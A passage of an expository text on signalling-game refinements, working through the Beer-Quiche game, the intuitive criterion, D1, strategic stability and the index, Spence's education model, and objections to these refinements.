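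| Type | Keeps to quiche | Drinks beer, receiver duels | Drinks beer, receiver does not duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wimp | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Beer is now worse for the wimp than quiche whatever the receiver does, so we can delete beer as an option for the wimp. Only surly senders can then drink beer, and the receiver does worse by fighting them than by not fighting, so we can also delete the duel after beer. The surly sender now gets 3 from beer and 2 from quiche, so he drinks beer, which rules out the quiche outcome.

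In the smaller game for the beer outcome, a surly sender is guaranteed 3 if he drinks beer, and a wimp is guaranteed 2. Quiche would give the surly sender only 0 or 2, so we delete it for him. Only the wimp can then eat quiche, so the receiver duels anyone who does. The wimp would get 1 from quiche, so he drinks beer and gets 2.

The main assumption, built into the smaller game, is that a quiche eater is guaranteed his payoff. In the real game, he gets it only if the receiver keeps leaving quiche eaters alone. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected to this assumption.

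With more than two types, a further choice arises. Several types may survive the first step, and each may have a different response to fear. Under the intuitive criterion an equilibrium passes if each of them can fear its own worst response, even though the receiver can give only one. van Damme distinguishes a stricter test, in which a single response must deter all the remaining types at once. In Beer-Quiche only one type remains, so the two tests agree. (D1 is stricter again, because it can strike off a type that might gain from the message, if another type would gain whenever it would.)

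### Forward induction

Kreps and Sobel trace the criterion to the economist Sanford Grossman, who used it informally in 1981 in work on warranties as signals of quality. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published a theory of which equilibria are strategically stable. Cho and Kreps gave the criterion a general definition in 1987. They presented their refinements as consequences of Kohlberg and Mertens's theory, as did Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel in a parallel paper that year.

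Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution to respect forward induction. Lecture slides from MIT (2024) contrast this with backward induction, the older principle that players will act rationally from now on, whatever they have done so far. Backward induction makes sense if unexpected moves are mistakes, from which the other players learn nothing. Under forward induction, a player who sees an unexpected move should treat it as deliberate where possible and look for a rational purpose behind it.

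A game without hidden types shows the difference. The first player can stay out, which gives both players 2, or go in. If he goes in, the players simultaneously choose left or right. If both choose left, the first player gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both choose right, the first gets 1 and the second gets 3. If they choose differently, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, the first player stays out because he expects the second to choose right.

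Suppose he goes in anyway. If the move was a slip, the second player has no reason to change her mind about what comes next, and right remains a sensible choice. But if he went in on purpose, he must be planning to choose left, because right would give him at most 1 and he could have had 2 by staying out. She should therefore choose left as well. He then gets 3, so the equilibrium in which he stays out fails.

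The second player infers what the first player intends to do, while the receiver in Beer-Quiche infers what type of person the sender is. Both base this on what the other player turned down, which is a sure 2 from staying out in the first game and eating quiche without a fight in Beer-Quiche.

A result about redundant strategies makes it harder to accept backward induction while treating forward induction as an optional guess about how people read each other. Suppose that the first player, after going in, has a third option, which is to toss a weighted coin that gives both players 2 with probability 3/4 and otherwise commits him to left. This option is redundant because he could already stay out with probability 3/4 and go in and choose left with probability 1/4.

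Yet the coin changes what backward induction implies. Once he is in, the coin is better for him than right, whatever the second player does. It gives him 2.25 rather than 0 if she chooses left, and 1.5 rather than 1 if she chooses right. So he will never choose right. She does better with left against either of his other two options, and his best reply to left is also left. Left for both is therefore the only equilibrium once he has gone in, so he goes in. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games* (Pahl and Pimienta, 2025) uses this version of the game to show that a solution based only on backward induction can change when someone adds a redundant option.

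Invariance, the principle that a solution should not depend on redundant options, rules out the equilibrium in which the first player stays out. *On Forward Induction* proves more generally that, in two-player games where the players never forget what they knew or did, invariance and a slightly strengthened form of backward induction together imply forward induction. A theorist who rejects forward induction therefore also has to reject one of those two principles.

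### Strategic stability

Kohlberg and Mertens selected sets of equilibria because they thought that criteria applied to one equilibrium at a time had inherent limits. *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria* explains that this makes no difference to predictions in most games, since all the equilibria in a connected set lead to the same outcome unless the payoffs contain exact coincidences. Beer-Quiche has two such sets, the beer family and the quiche family.

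Strategic stability, as originally defined, is a property of sets of equilibria. Suppose that players must make each possible mistake with some tiny probability. Whatever the relative sizes of these probabilities, the game with mistakes must have an equilibrium close to the set, and the set must be as small as this requirement allows. A sequential equilibrium needs to fit only one pattern of mistakes.

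Suppose 9,000 surly senders and 1,000 wimps play the original game, and one in every thousand of each type picks the wrong breakfast by accident. In the quiche outcome, 9 surly senders and 1 wimp drink beer by mistake. The receiver would fight beer drinkers only if at least half of them were wimps, so 8 more wimps would have to drink beer on purpose. Wimps won't do this, because beer is equilibrium-dominated for them. The receiver therefore leaves beer drinkers alone, all the surly senders switch to beer, and no equilibrium remains near the quiche outcome.

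In the beer outcome, the same accidents lead 9 surly senders and 1 wimp to eat quiche. Again the receiver will not fight unless there are 8 more wimps. This time wimps do want to switch, because quiche without a duel gives them 3 instead of 2. Once 8 of them have switched, half of the quiche eaters are wimps, and the receiver is indifferent between fighting and not fighting. If he fights half of the quiche eaters, a wimp gets 2 from either breakfast, so no more wimps switch. The game with mistakes thus has an equilibrium in which more than 99% of the wimps still drink beer. A different accident rate would change the number of wimps who switch, but the adjustment would work the same way.

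A pattern of mistakes can undermine the beliefs that an equilibrium needs, but the equilibrium survives if the suspected type has a motive to send the unexpected message often enough to restore those beliefs. A type has no such motive if the message is equilibrium-dominated for it, which is why stable outcomes pass the intuitive criterion. Van Damme derives this result from a general property that Mertens proved for a refined definition of stability. If a strategy is not a best reply to any equilibrium in a stable set, then that set still contains a stable set of the game without the strategy. In the quiche family, drinking beer is never a best reply for the wimp. When that strategy is deleted, surly senders leave the quiche outcome, so the quiche family is not stable.

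Kreps and Sobel state a general result established by Banks and Sobel and by Cho and Kreps. In signalling games with finitely many types, messages and responses, and apart from coincidences in the payoffs, any equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion has an outcome that is not strategically stable. Since every game has a stable set, the criterion cannot reject every equilibrium of such a game. Many economic models allow a continuum of prices or years of education, and Kreps and Sobel admit that the justification applies to these models only "in spirit".

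Stability is hard to check and explain, and Cho and Kreps had "mixed feelings" about it, according to *Cho and Kreps* (2013), a blog summary of their paper. The intuitive criterion is weaker than stability, but it uses an argument that a player might actually go through.

### Payoff changes and the index

Kohlberg and Mertens also considered small changes in payoffs. A set of equilibria is hyperstable if every slight change in the payoffs leaves an equilibrium close to the set, in the game and in every version of it with redundant strategies added.

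Suppose that in Beer-Quiche, each of the receiver's plans that includes a duel costs him 0.001 points. In the quiche outcome he is better off dropping his threat to duel beer drinkers, because no wimp will drink beer. The surly senders then switch to beer, and the outcome is gone. In the beer outcome, dropping the threat would tempt wimps to eat quiche. Once 1% of them do so, which is one sender in every thousand, the expected gain from duelling quiche eaters covers the cost of the threat. If the receiver is ready to fight quiche eaters half the time, the wimps are indifferent between beer and quiche, and 99% of them go on drinking beer.

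Showing directly that an outcome is hyperstable would require checking every small change in every version of the game. Pahl and Pimienta prove that in two-player games, apart from those with exceptional payoffs, a set of equilibria is hyperstable if and only if its index, a whole number, is not zero.

The index comes from the mathematics of fixed points, which are the points that a function leaves unchanged. The equilibria of a game can be described as the fixed points of a certain function. If the function has only one variable, its fixed points lie where its graph meets the diagonal line on which output equals input. The index is +1 where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, and −1 where it crosses from below to above. The indices of two neighbouring crossings in opposite directions add up to zero, and bending the curve away from the diagonal can remove both crossings. A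 single crossing cannot be removed this way, because the curve still has to get from one side of the diagonal to the other.

Two rules give most of the indices in small games. A strict equilibrium, in which any player who changed plan alone would be worse off, has index +1. The indices of all the sets of equilibria in a game add up to +1. In the game with the option of staying out, the equilibrium in which the first player goes in and both choose left is strict, so it has index +1. The only other set of equilibria, in which he stays out, must therefore have index 0.

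For the quiche outcome, Pahl and Pimienta look at a smaller game that contains only departures from quiche. The sender chooses which types switch to beer, and the receiver chooses whether to fight beer drinkers. This game has three equilibria:

- only surly senders switch and the receiver does not fight, which gives the sender an average payoff of 3;
- only wimps switch and the receiver fights, which gives 1.8;
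- the sender switches only the surly type with probability 1/10 and only the wimp with probability 9/10, and the receiver fights with probability 5/8, which gives 1.875.

If everyone eats quiche, the sender's average payoff is 2.1. One of the three equilibria would give the sender 3 for switching, so the receiver's behaviour in it cannot support the quiche outcome, but the receiver's behaviour in the other two can. The two pure equilibria are strict and have index +1 each, and the indices must sum to +1, so the mixed equilibrium has index −1. The indices of the two equilibria that can support quiche therefore sum to zero, and Pahl and Pimienta show that this gives the quiche outcome index 0. The beer outcome is the only other equilibrium outcome, so it has index +1.

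Hyperstability is a stronger requirement than the intuitive criterion. Every hyperstable outcome of a signalling game passes the criterion, again apart from exceptional payoffs, but some outcomes with index 0 also pass it. Pahl and Pimienta give an example from Cho and Kreps's own paper, a game in which both types send the same message and the receiver has three possible responses. The outcome satisfies the intuitive criterion and even D1, yet a small change in the payoffs of some equivalent version of the game would eliminate it, whereas no such change would eliminate the beer outcome.

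## Which message preferences decide the outcome

To see which message preferences lead the intuitive criterion to reject the quiche outcome, suppose that each type may prefer either beer or quiche. Surly senders are still the majority (*p* > 1/2), and each type's preference is still smaller than the stake *D*.

Both pooling outcomes are then perfect Bayesian equilibria, whatever the signs of the message preferences, because the certainty of a duel after the unused breakfast still deters both types from choosing it. Only a refinement could select between them.

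### The intuitive criterion and the signs

Start from the quiche outcome. The best that a switch to beer can bring a type is *v*, when the receiver does not duel, so beer is equilibrium-dominated for a type exactly when the type dislikes beer. That leaves four combinations:

- If surly senders like beer and wimps dislike it, the receiver must take a beer drinker for surly and leave him alone. A surly sender then gains v_s by switching, and the quiche outcome fails.
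- If both types like beer, the receiver cannot rule out either. He may suspect a wimp and duel, so the outcome passes.
- If surly senders dislike beer and wimps like it, the receiver must suspect a wimp. He duels, and the outcome passes.
- If both types dislike beer, neither has any reason to switch, and the outcome passes.

The quiche outcome therefore fails the intuitive criterion exactly when v_s is positive and v_w is negative. By the same argument, the beer outcome fails exactly when v_s is negative and v_w is positive.

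This rule does not depend on the size of the preferences. If the surly sender prefers beer by a millionth of a point and the wimp prefers quiche by a millionth, the result is the same as with the original preferences of 1. The criterion compares quiche without a duel to beer without a duel, so the payoff from avoiding the duel cancels and even the smallest preference decides the comparison.

The quiche outcome survives the rule if wimps prefer beer to quiche very slightly, even when surly senders prefer it strongly. The speech that Cho and Kreps imagined then fails, because a wimp would also gain by ordering beer if it did not lead to a duel. The receiver therefore has no reason to rule out a wimp when someone orders beer.

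### D1 and the risk each type would run

A surly sender who likes beer more than a wimp does would accept a greater risk of a duel to get it. Suppose avoiding a duel is worth 2 to either sender, and beer is worth 0.02 more than quiche to the surly sender and 0.01 more to the wimp. The surly sender then gains from switching to beer if the chance of a duel is below 1%, and the wimp gains only if it is below 0.5%. Between those figures, only surly senders want to switch.

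Criterion D1 uses this difference. Cho and Kreps (1987) formulated it, building on an idea in Banks and Sobel's *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (1987). For a given equilibrium and unused message, each type has a set of responses, including randomised ones, that would leave it at least as well off as in the equilibrium. If another type would be strictly better off under every response in that set, the receiver must give the first type probability zero. Where no type would gain under any response, D1 does not restrict beliefs.

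In the quiche outcome, a wimp is willing to drink beer when the chance of a duel is at most v_w/*D*, and never if v_w is negative. A surly sender strictly gains from beer when the chance is below v_s/*D*. If v_s is positive and larger than v_w, a surly sender strictly gains at every chance of a duel that a wimp would accept. The receiver must then attribute beer to surly senders, so he does not duel and they switch to beer. If v_w is at least as large as v_s, he can still suspect a wimp. If v_s is zero or negative, no response makes a surly sender better off with beer, and the outcome stands.

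D1 therefore rejects the quiche outcome exactly when v_s is above both zero and v_w, and the beer outcome exactly when v_s is below both. It never rejects both outcomes, because surly senders would have to like beer for the first rejection and dislike it for the second.

The outcome now depends on whether wimps like beer less than surly senders do, not on whether they like it at all. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) gives a small example with the same structure. A sender of high or low type can stay out, which gives 0, or go in. Going in gives the high type 2 if the receiver responds well and −2 if he responds badly, and gives the low type 1 or −3. Both types would gain from going in if the receiver responded well, so the intuitive criterion allows the equilibrium in which both stay out. But the high type gets 1 more than the low type under either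 response. It gains from going in once the chance of a good response passes one half, while the low type needs a chance above three quarters. D1 therefore attributes going in to the high type and rejects the equilibrium.

D1 relies on responses that the receiver would rarely give. A surly sender and a wimp who both like beer would both gain from switching to it if the receiver never duelled beer drinkers, and both would lose if he always did. Their incentives differ only when he duels beer drinkers between 0.5% and 1% of the time, and he would randomise like that only if he thought a beer drinker equally likely to be surly or a wimp. It is more natural to suppose that senders are unsure how the receiver will react, and that some of them expect a risk that a surly sender would run and a wimp would not. But wimps who expect a risk below 0.5% would then switch too, so giving them probability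 zero is a strong step.

### Weaker and stronger relatives

Banks and Sobel's own condition, divinity, is weaker. In Wolitzky's summary, the receiver can give the less eager type any probability up to its prior, instead of having to give it zero. A receiver who sees an unexpected beer can believe that wimps are as common among beer drinkers as in the population, but not more common.

When most senders are surly, the receiver can reject the quiche outcome, as D1 does, by assuming only that beer is not evidence of being a wimp, even if he doubts that it proves surliness. If the prior probability of a wimp is 0.1, he puts that probability at no more than 0.1 after seeing beer, and he duels only if it is at least one half.

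Two other tests go further than D1. Universal divinity, also due to Banks and Sobel, rules out a type if every response that makes it willing to send the message would make *some* other type strictly better off, and that other type can differ from one response to the next. A hiring game from Wolitzky's slides shows the difference. A firm of high, medium or low quality either hires a worker or passes, and passing gives every firm 0. A hired worker chooses an effort level and wants it to match the firm's quality. The table gives each firm's payoff from hiring.

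| Firm's quality | High effort | Medium effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 1 | −2 |
| Medium | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium no firm hires, because the worker would assume that a firm that hired was low-quality and would make little effort. Suppose the worker chose between medium and low effort with equal probability. The low-quality firm would break even, the medium-quality firm would gain 1 and the high-quality firm would lose 0.5. If the worker made high effort a fifth of the time and low effort otherwise, the low-quality firm would still break even, but the high-quality firm would gain 1.6 and the medium-quality firm would lose 1.6. Neither of the better firms gains in every case where the low-quality firm is willing to hire, so D1 does not rule out the low-quality firm. But at least one of them gains in each such case, so universal divinity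 does rule it out. The worker then makes at least medium effort, every firm wants to hire, and the equilibrium fails.

The third test, "never a weak best response", goes back to Kohlberg and Mertens. It uses only the responses to an unused message that would give a type exactly its equilibrium payoff. If each of these responses would make some other type strictly better off than in equilibrium, the receiver must rule out the first type. Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, dislike that an equilibrium can fail this test when the only type that would want to deviate is one the test has already ruled out.

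D1, universal divinity and "never a weak best response" select the same outcomes in Beer-Quiche. Cho and Sobel prove that the three agree whenever all types rank the receiver's responses, including randomised ones, in the same way. Beer-Quiche meets this condition because both types prefer a lower chance of a duel and the receiver has only two responses to randomise between. Cho and Sobel also show that in finite games of this kind, apart from coincidences in the payoffs, an outcome passes D1 if and only if it is strategically stable. The ranking rule therefore also identifies the stable outcomes, and none of these stronger concepts gives a sharper answer than D1.

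### Four pairs of small preferences

The next table applies both rules with the original stake of 2, nine surly senders for every wimp, and message preferences of 0.01 or 0.02.

| Surly sender's preference for beer | Wimp's preference for beer | Pooling outcomes that pass the intuitive criterion | Pooling outcomes that pass D1 | Semi-separating equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | Beer | Beer | None |
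| 0.02 | 0.01 | Beer and quiche | Beer | None |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Beer and quiche | Beer and quiche | Yes |
| −0.01 | −0.02 | Beer and quiche | Beer and quiche | Yes |

**Opposite tastes (0.01 and −0.01).** This is the original game with the preferences divided by a hundred, and both tests still reject the quiche outcome.

**Both types prefer beer, surly senders by 0.02 and wimps by 0.01.** The intuitive criterion allows the quiche outcome, but D1 rejects it. Mistakes show why it matters that surly senders have the stronger preference. In the same population of 9,000 surly senders and 1,000 wimps, suppose again that 9 surly senders and 1 wimp drink beer by accident. The receiver will duel beer drinkers only if about 8 more wimps choose beer on purpose. Wimps will do so only while the chance of a duel is at most 0.5%, and even at 0.5% a surly sender gains 0.01 by switching to beer. Surly senders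 therefore switch in large numbers, the receiver stops duelling beer drinkers, and the quiche outcome breaks down.

**Both types like beer, and wimps like it more (0.01 for surly senders, 0.02 for wimps).** The quiche outcome survives the same accidents. Eight wimps switch to beer on purpose, the receiver duels 1% of beer drinkers, and the remaining wimps are then indifferent between beer and quiche. A surly sender who switched would gain 0.01 from the beer but lose an expected 0.02 from the risk of a duel, so he stays with quiche. The quiche outcome also survives D1, under which the receiver attributes an unexpected beer to the wimp, the type more eager to switch. The beer outcome survives too, because neither type would switch to quiche even if it carried no risk of a duel.

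This game also has an equilibrium that the original does not, in which all the wimps drink beer and each surly sender drinks it with probability 1/9. Out of 10,000 senders, 1,000 wimps and 1,000 surly senders drink beer, so the receiver is indifferent after beer, and he duels with probability 0.005. This risk lowers a beer drinker's expected payoff by 0.01, which is exactly what a surly sender gains from drinking beer, while a wimp is still 0.01 better off with beer. The other 8,000 surly senders eat quiche, and the receiver does not duel them. In the original game surly senders could not randomise, because the risk that made them indifferent would lead every wimp to eat quiche. Here wimps like beer more than surly senders do, so they keep drinking it. Both messages are used, so there are no beliefs about unused messages for the tests to restrict, and the equilibrium passes them all.

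Everyone does at least as well in the equilibrium where both types drink beer as in the other two. If quiche without a duel is worth 0 to each type, the surly sender gets 0.01 when everyone drinks beer and 0 in the others. The wimp gets 0.02 when everyone drinks beer, 0.01 in the semi-separating equilibrium and 0 when everyone eats quiche. The receiver is right nine times out of ten in each. But D1 and strategic stability accept all three equilibria. Both tests depend on who would gain from sending an unused message, and because the wimp is eager for beer, an unexpected beer suggests that the sender is a wimp.

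**Both types dislike beer, wimps more (surly −0.01, wimp −0.02).** This is the previous game with the two breakfasts swapped, so it has the same three kinds of equilibrium. In the beer outcome, all 10,000 people drink beer though none of them likes it, because the receiver would take anyone who chose quiche for a wimp. D1 supports this belief because the wimp gains more from quiche and would accept a 1% risk of a duel to get it, while the surly sender would accept only 0.5%. The quiche outcome also passes, since no sender would gain by switching to beer. Beer is a textbook costly signal here, as the surly type dislikes it slightly less, but the refinements do not determine whether anyone sends it.

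### When wimps are indifferent

The two rules also differ when the wimp is indifferent between beer and quiche, so that v_w = 0. Suppose the surly sender prefers beer by 0.01. In the quiche outcome, a wimp who switched to beer and escaped a duel would get the same payoff as before. Wolitzky's definition rules out a type only if the message would leave it strictly worse off, so the receiver can still believe that a beer drinker is a wimp. The receiver may therefore duel after seeing beer, and the quiche outcome passes the intuitive criterion.

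When the wimp is indifferent between beer and quiche, D1 still rejects the equilibrium in which both types eat quiche. The wimp is willing to drink beer only if there is no chance of a duel, and in that case the surly sender gains 0.01. Changing the wimp's taste for beer from −0.000001 to 0 therefore stops the intuitive criterion from rejecting this equilibrium, but D1 rejects it either way. D1 stops rejecting it when v_w reaches v_s, because the two types would then run the same risks to drink beer.

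This matters in applications where the message has no natural appeal for the less desirable type. For simplicity, many models give a message a cost for one type and no cost for the other. What the intuitive criterion rejects can then depend on which type has the zero cost and on whether the modeller writes zero or a tiny negative number.

### Single-crossing

The ranking of the preferences is a simple case of single-crossing, the condition that one type is always relatively more willing than another to send the higher message. In Cho and Sobel's version, if a lower type likes a higher message and its response at least as much as a lower message and its response, every higher type strictly prefers the former. If the surly sender is the higher type and beer the higher message, the condition holds exactly when v_s exceeds v_w, because a wimp accepts beer when the extra risk of a duel is at most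 v_w/*D* and a surly sender strictly prefers it when the extra risk is below v_s/*D*. If v_w exceeds v_s, the condition holds with quiche as the higher message.

Fudenberg and He reach the same comparison without reference to any particular equilibrium. They call a message more compatible with one type than with another if it is the first type's only best choice whenever the receiver's behaviour makes it a best choice for the second. When the payoffs from the message and the response add up, as they do in Beer-Quiche, it is enough to check how much more the first type gets than the second from each message. Beer is therefore more compatible with surly senders whenever v_s is greater than v_w, and a taste common to both types does not affect the comparison.

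Single-crossing alone does not select an outcome. When both types dislike beer and wimps dislike it more, single-crossing holds but both pooling outcomes survive. Cho and Sobel's uniqueness result also assumes that all types prefer higher responses, that the receiver gives higher responses to higher types, and that messages and responses vary continuously. With a single kind of message and a regularity condition on payoffs, exactly one equilibrium outcome then passes D1.

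Their example, a version of Spence's education game, shows how the proof works. Half the workers have a productivity of 2/3 and half have a productivity of 1, and employers pay what they expect a worker to produce. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1/2 and the more productive ones 1/4. Suppose nobody gets any education, so everyone earns 5/6.

1. Someone acquires 0.1 units. The less productive worker would do this for a wage of at least 0.883, and the more productive one for anything above 0.858.
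2. Under D1, the employer must conclude that the worker is the productive one, and pays 1.
3. A productive worker therefore gets 0.975 instead of 0.833, and the pooling outcome fails.

The same small increase in education breaks pooling at every level except the highest available, where no increase is possible. D1 selects a unique outcome, in which the less productive worker takes no education and the more productive one takes 2/3 of a unit, the least that the other would not copy. The more productive worker's payoff is 5/6, the same as when nobody studied, while the less productive worker's payoff falls from 5/6 to 2/3.

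Divinity would not have been enough in this game, because it lets the employer keep his prior belief after seeing 0.1 units of education. He would then still pay 5/6, and the productive worker would gain nothing from the education he paid for. The weaker condition is enough in Beer-Quiche because the prior belief there is already favourable enough to prevent a duel.

In Spence's game with two types, the intuitive criterion selects the same outcome as D1, as Wolitzky's slides explain, but with three types it does not. The criterion rules out the lowest type at a given level of education only if that type would not want that much education even at the highest type's wage. A middle type who acquires that much education can be sure only of its own type's wage, and may prefer to stay in the pool. D1 avoids this problem by comparing types under each response separately.

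D1 may not select a unique equilibrium if messages or responses come in steps. Cho and Sobel restrict the same workers to either no education or one full unit. A full unit costs the productive worker 1/4 and can raise his wage by at most 1/6, so he does not leave the pool. The game has three equilibria, one pooling, one separating and one in between, and all three satisfy D1, as Zeng also notes. Cho and Sobel also find a continuum of pooling outcomes when education is continuous but the employer can pay only two wages, because workers who already earn the higher wage cannot gain by being recognised as more productive.

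Beer-Quiche has only two messages and two responses. When most senders are surly, a pool already gets the best response, so a surly sender gains nothing by being recognised and leaves the pool only if he prefers the other breakfast for its own sake. The D1 rule therefore depends on the sign of v_s, meaning which breakfast he prefers, as well as on the ranking of the types' preferences. In the education game, the ranking alone is enough to make productive workers acquire education that nobody enjoys.

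### What the players have to know

The intuitive criterion and D1 both treat the payoffs as common knowledge. The receiver must know the tastes of each type, the sender must know that he knows them, and so on. For the intuitive criterion, they must know which breakfast each type prefers, though these preferences may be too small for anyone to notice in ordinary behaviour. D1 also requires the receiver to know which type's preference is stronger, even when both types prefer the same breakfast.

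D1 also requires the receiver to know the stakes. If the two types lose different amounts from a duel, D1 compares each type's preference divided by its own stake. Suppose again that both types like beer, by 0.02 for the surly sender and 0.01 for the wimp, and that a surly sender loses 2 in a duel but a wimp loses only 0.5. The surly sender would accept up to a 1% risk of a duel to have beer, and the wimp up to 2%, so the wimp is now more willing to switch and the quiche outcome passes D1. The sign rule doesn't depend on the stakes in this way, because a wimp who dislikes beer has no reason to switch to it, however little he minds fighting.

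A few senders with unusual preferences can change which outcomes survive. Suppose surly senders prefer beer to quiche by 0.01 and most wimps prefer quiche by 0.01, but a few wimps prefer beer by 0.02. The intuitive criterion no longer rules out every wimp as a beer drinker, so the receiver may suspect that a beer drinker is one of these exceptions and duel. The outcome in which everyone chooses quiche therefore passes. It also passes D1, because these few wimps would accept a greater risk of a duel to have beer than a surly sender would. If they preferred beer by only 0.005, the outcome would still pass the intuitive criterion but would fail D1. These results hold even if only one sender in a million is an exception.

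In the version with mistakes, the number of beer-loving wimps matters because the receiver will duel beer drinkers only if at least 8 wimps drink beer on purpose. With three such wimps among the 10,000 senders, most beer drinkers are surly and the quiche outcome breaks down, but with twenty it can hold. The formal tests accept it in both cases because they consider mistakes that are rarer than beer-loving wimps, however few there are. A practical application would need to establish whether surly senders who slip are more common than wimps with unusual tastes.

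Cho and Sobel acknowledge this weakness in their conclusion. The outcome that D1 selects depends on which types are possible and hardly at all on how likely they are, so adding an unlikely type can change it dramatically. Cho and Sobel also cite work by Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine showing that outcomes a refinement rejects in one game can often be the limits of well-behaved equilibria in slightly different games. If the players are in one of those games, a modeller who applies the sign rule to the simplified version may reject an outcome that the players have no reason to leave.

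## Objections to the intuitive criterion

The intuitive criterion's case against the quiche outcome rests on four assumptions about an unexpected order of beer:

1. The equilibrium payoff is secure. A wimp can count on 3 from quiche, because the receiver will go on leaving quiche eaters alone.
2. The deviation is deliberate. Whoever orders beer does so on purpose, in the hope of doing better.
3. The receiver draws the inference. He sees that a wimp had nothing to gain, concludes that the beer drinker is surly, and does not duel.
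4. The sender knows this. A surly sender predicts the receiver's inference and therefore orders beer.

Zeng quotes Cho and Kreps as admitting that the criterion is "not completely intuitive". The best-known objection, which they credit to Joseph Stiglitz, is that the last two assumptions undermine the first.

### Stiglitz's objection

If every surly sender can predict that the receiver will take beer drinkers to be surly, they all order beer, and only wimps still eat quiche. The receiver can work this out too, so he duels quiche eaters, and a wimp who eats quiche gets 1. But the receiver ruled out wimps as beer drinkers only because a wimp would give up a payoff of 3 from quiche. A wimp who expects only 1 from quiche would rather drink beer and get 2, so the receiver no longer has grounds to be certain that a beer drinker is surly.

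Wolitzky objects more generally that if players can explain their deviations in speeches, as Cho and Kreps imagined, then a model should include those speeches and everything the players infer from them or from silence.

In Beer-Quiche, following the reasoning to its end gives the same answer as the criterion:

1. Surly senders switch to beer, and their payoff rises from 2 to 3.
2. The receiver duels quiche eaters, so the wimps' payoff falls from 3 to 1.
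3. Wimps switch to beer too, which gives them 2.
4. One beer drinker in ten is now a wimp. The receiver still prefers not to duel, and nobody wants to change again.

In the beer outcome, both types drink beer, so the receiver is wrong about one beer drinker in ten when he concludes that a beer drinker must be surly. The mistake does not hurt the surly sender, because the receiver leaves beer drinkers alone as long as fewer than half of them are wimps. The argument is the same if surly senders prefer beer by only 0.01 and wimps prefer quiche by only 0.01. When most senders are surly and the receiver can only duel or refrain, wimps who also drink beer never change his response.

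A defender of the criterion could answer that it applies to one sender switching while everyone else carries on as before. With 9,000 surly senders and 1,000 wimps, quiche eaters avoid a duel until more than 8,000 surly senders have switched to beer, because only then do wimps outnumber surly senders among those still eating quiche. A wimp who sees a few people drinking beer is therefore right to expect a payoff of 3 from quiche. But the argument for switching applies to all 9,000 surly senders at once, and if they all switch, the wimp can no longer expect that payoff.

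Kreps and Sobel acknowledge the criticism that if an equilibrium is suspect, nobody can take its payoffs for granted. Sobel, Stole and Zapater's *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games* (1990) studies the kind of smaller game that van Damme used, where the sender chooses between a sure payoff and an unused message. They admit that they have no formal justification for treating the response to the familiar message as settled and the response to the unused one as open. They motivate this by suggesting that people who have played for some time may know how the receiver reacts to the usual message but can only guess how he would react to an unusual one. Some later models derive refinements from such learning, and every outcome that survives the refinement in Clark and Fudenberg's *Justified Communication Equilibrium* (2021) also passes the intuitive criterion.

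### Where the objection changes the answer

In Spence's education model, the reasoning behind the intuitive criterion can be taken further than the criterion takes it. Zeng uses a version with two types of worker, of ability 1 and ability 2. Taking *m* units of education costs a worker *m* divided by his ability, and employers pay each worker the ability they expect him to have. If 1% of workers have ability 1 and nobody takes any education, every worker earns 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 1.99.

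The intuitive criterion rejects this pooling outcome. If a worker takes 0.015 units of education and receives the highest possible wage, 2, he is left with 1.985 if he is less able and 1.9925 if he is able. Only the able worker could gain, so the employer must conclude that a worker with this education is able and pay him 2. An able worker therefore gains 0.0025 by leaving the pool.

Suppose now that all the able workers do this. An employer who meets a worker with no education infers that he has ability 1 and pays him 1. The less able workers then take 0.015 units of education too, because that leaves them with far more than 1. Employers who foresee this pay 1.99 to a worker with 0.015 units, and the able worker ends up with 1.9825, less than he had before anyone moved.

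The objection depends on how the receiver's response varies with his belief. The employer pays 0.01 less once the less able workers have joined, which is four times what the able worker gained by standing out. But the receiver in Beer-Quiche does the same thing whether none or a tenth of the beer drinkers are wimps.

The criterion rules out every other pooling equilibrium in the same way and leaves only the separating outcome, in which the less able take no education and the able take one unit. One unit is just enough to stop the less able from copying, since a wage of 2 less a cost of 1 is no better than the 1 they earn without education. An able worker gets 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. Compared with pooling, the able lose 0.49 each and the less able lose 0.99. The average payoff falls from 1.99 to 1.495, and the whole difference is spent on education that makes nobody more productive.

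These payoffs don't depend on how many less able workers there are, as long as there are some. An able worker gets 1.5 whether one worker in a hundred is less able or one in a million, but he gets 2 if there are none. Kreps and Sobel think this is perhaps the least appealing feature of the theory. In their example, 99% of used cars are sound, and the owners of sound cars must still offer long warranties because of the other 1%. Pooling seems more reasonable to them, because under pooling the harm that bad cars do to the owners of sound ones shrinks as bad cars become rarer.

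The usual defence of the intuitive criterion is strategic stability, but this helps only partly here because stability is defined for finite games and education in this model is continuous. Even with finitely many education levels, instability would show only that some pattern of small mistakes upsets the pooling outcome. That is a weak reason to expect workers to settle on an outcome that is worse for all of them.

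Cai, Riley and Ye (2006), in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, respond by letting neighbouring types deviate together, so the receiver can attribute an unexpected message to a small pool of types as well as to a single type. Their test is somewhat stronger than the intuitive criterion, and they designed it to avoid selecting separating equilibria where separation makes no sense.

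### Deliberate or accidental

A receiver who takes an unexpected beer for an accident duels only if wimps are at least nine times as likely as surly senders to order beer by mistake. Suppose that among 10,000 senders, 50 wimps and 9 surly senders make this mistake. If another 42 surly senders, fewer than one in two hundred, ordered beer on purpose, most beer drinkers would be surly and the receiver would stop duelling. But if only a few did, the receiver would still duel, and each of them would get 1 instead of the 2 they would get from ordering quiche. The assumption that deviations are deliberate therefore matters most at the start, before enough surly senders order beer on purpose to make most beer drinkers surly.

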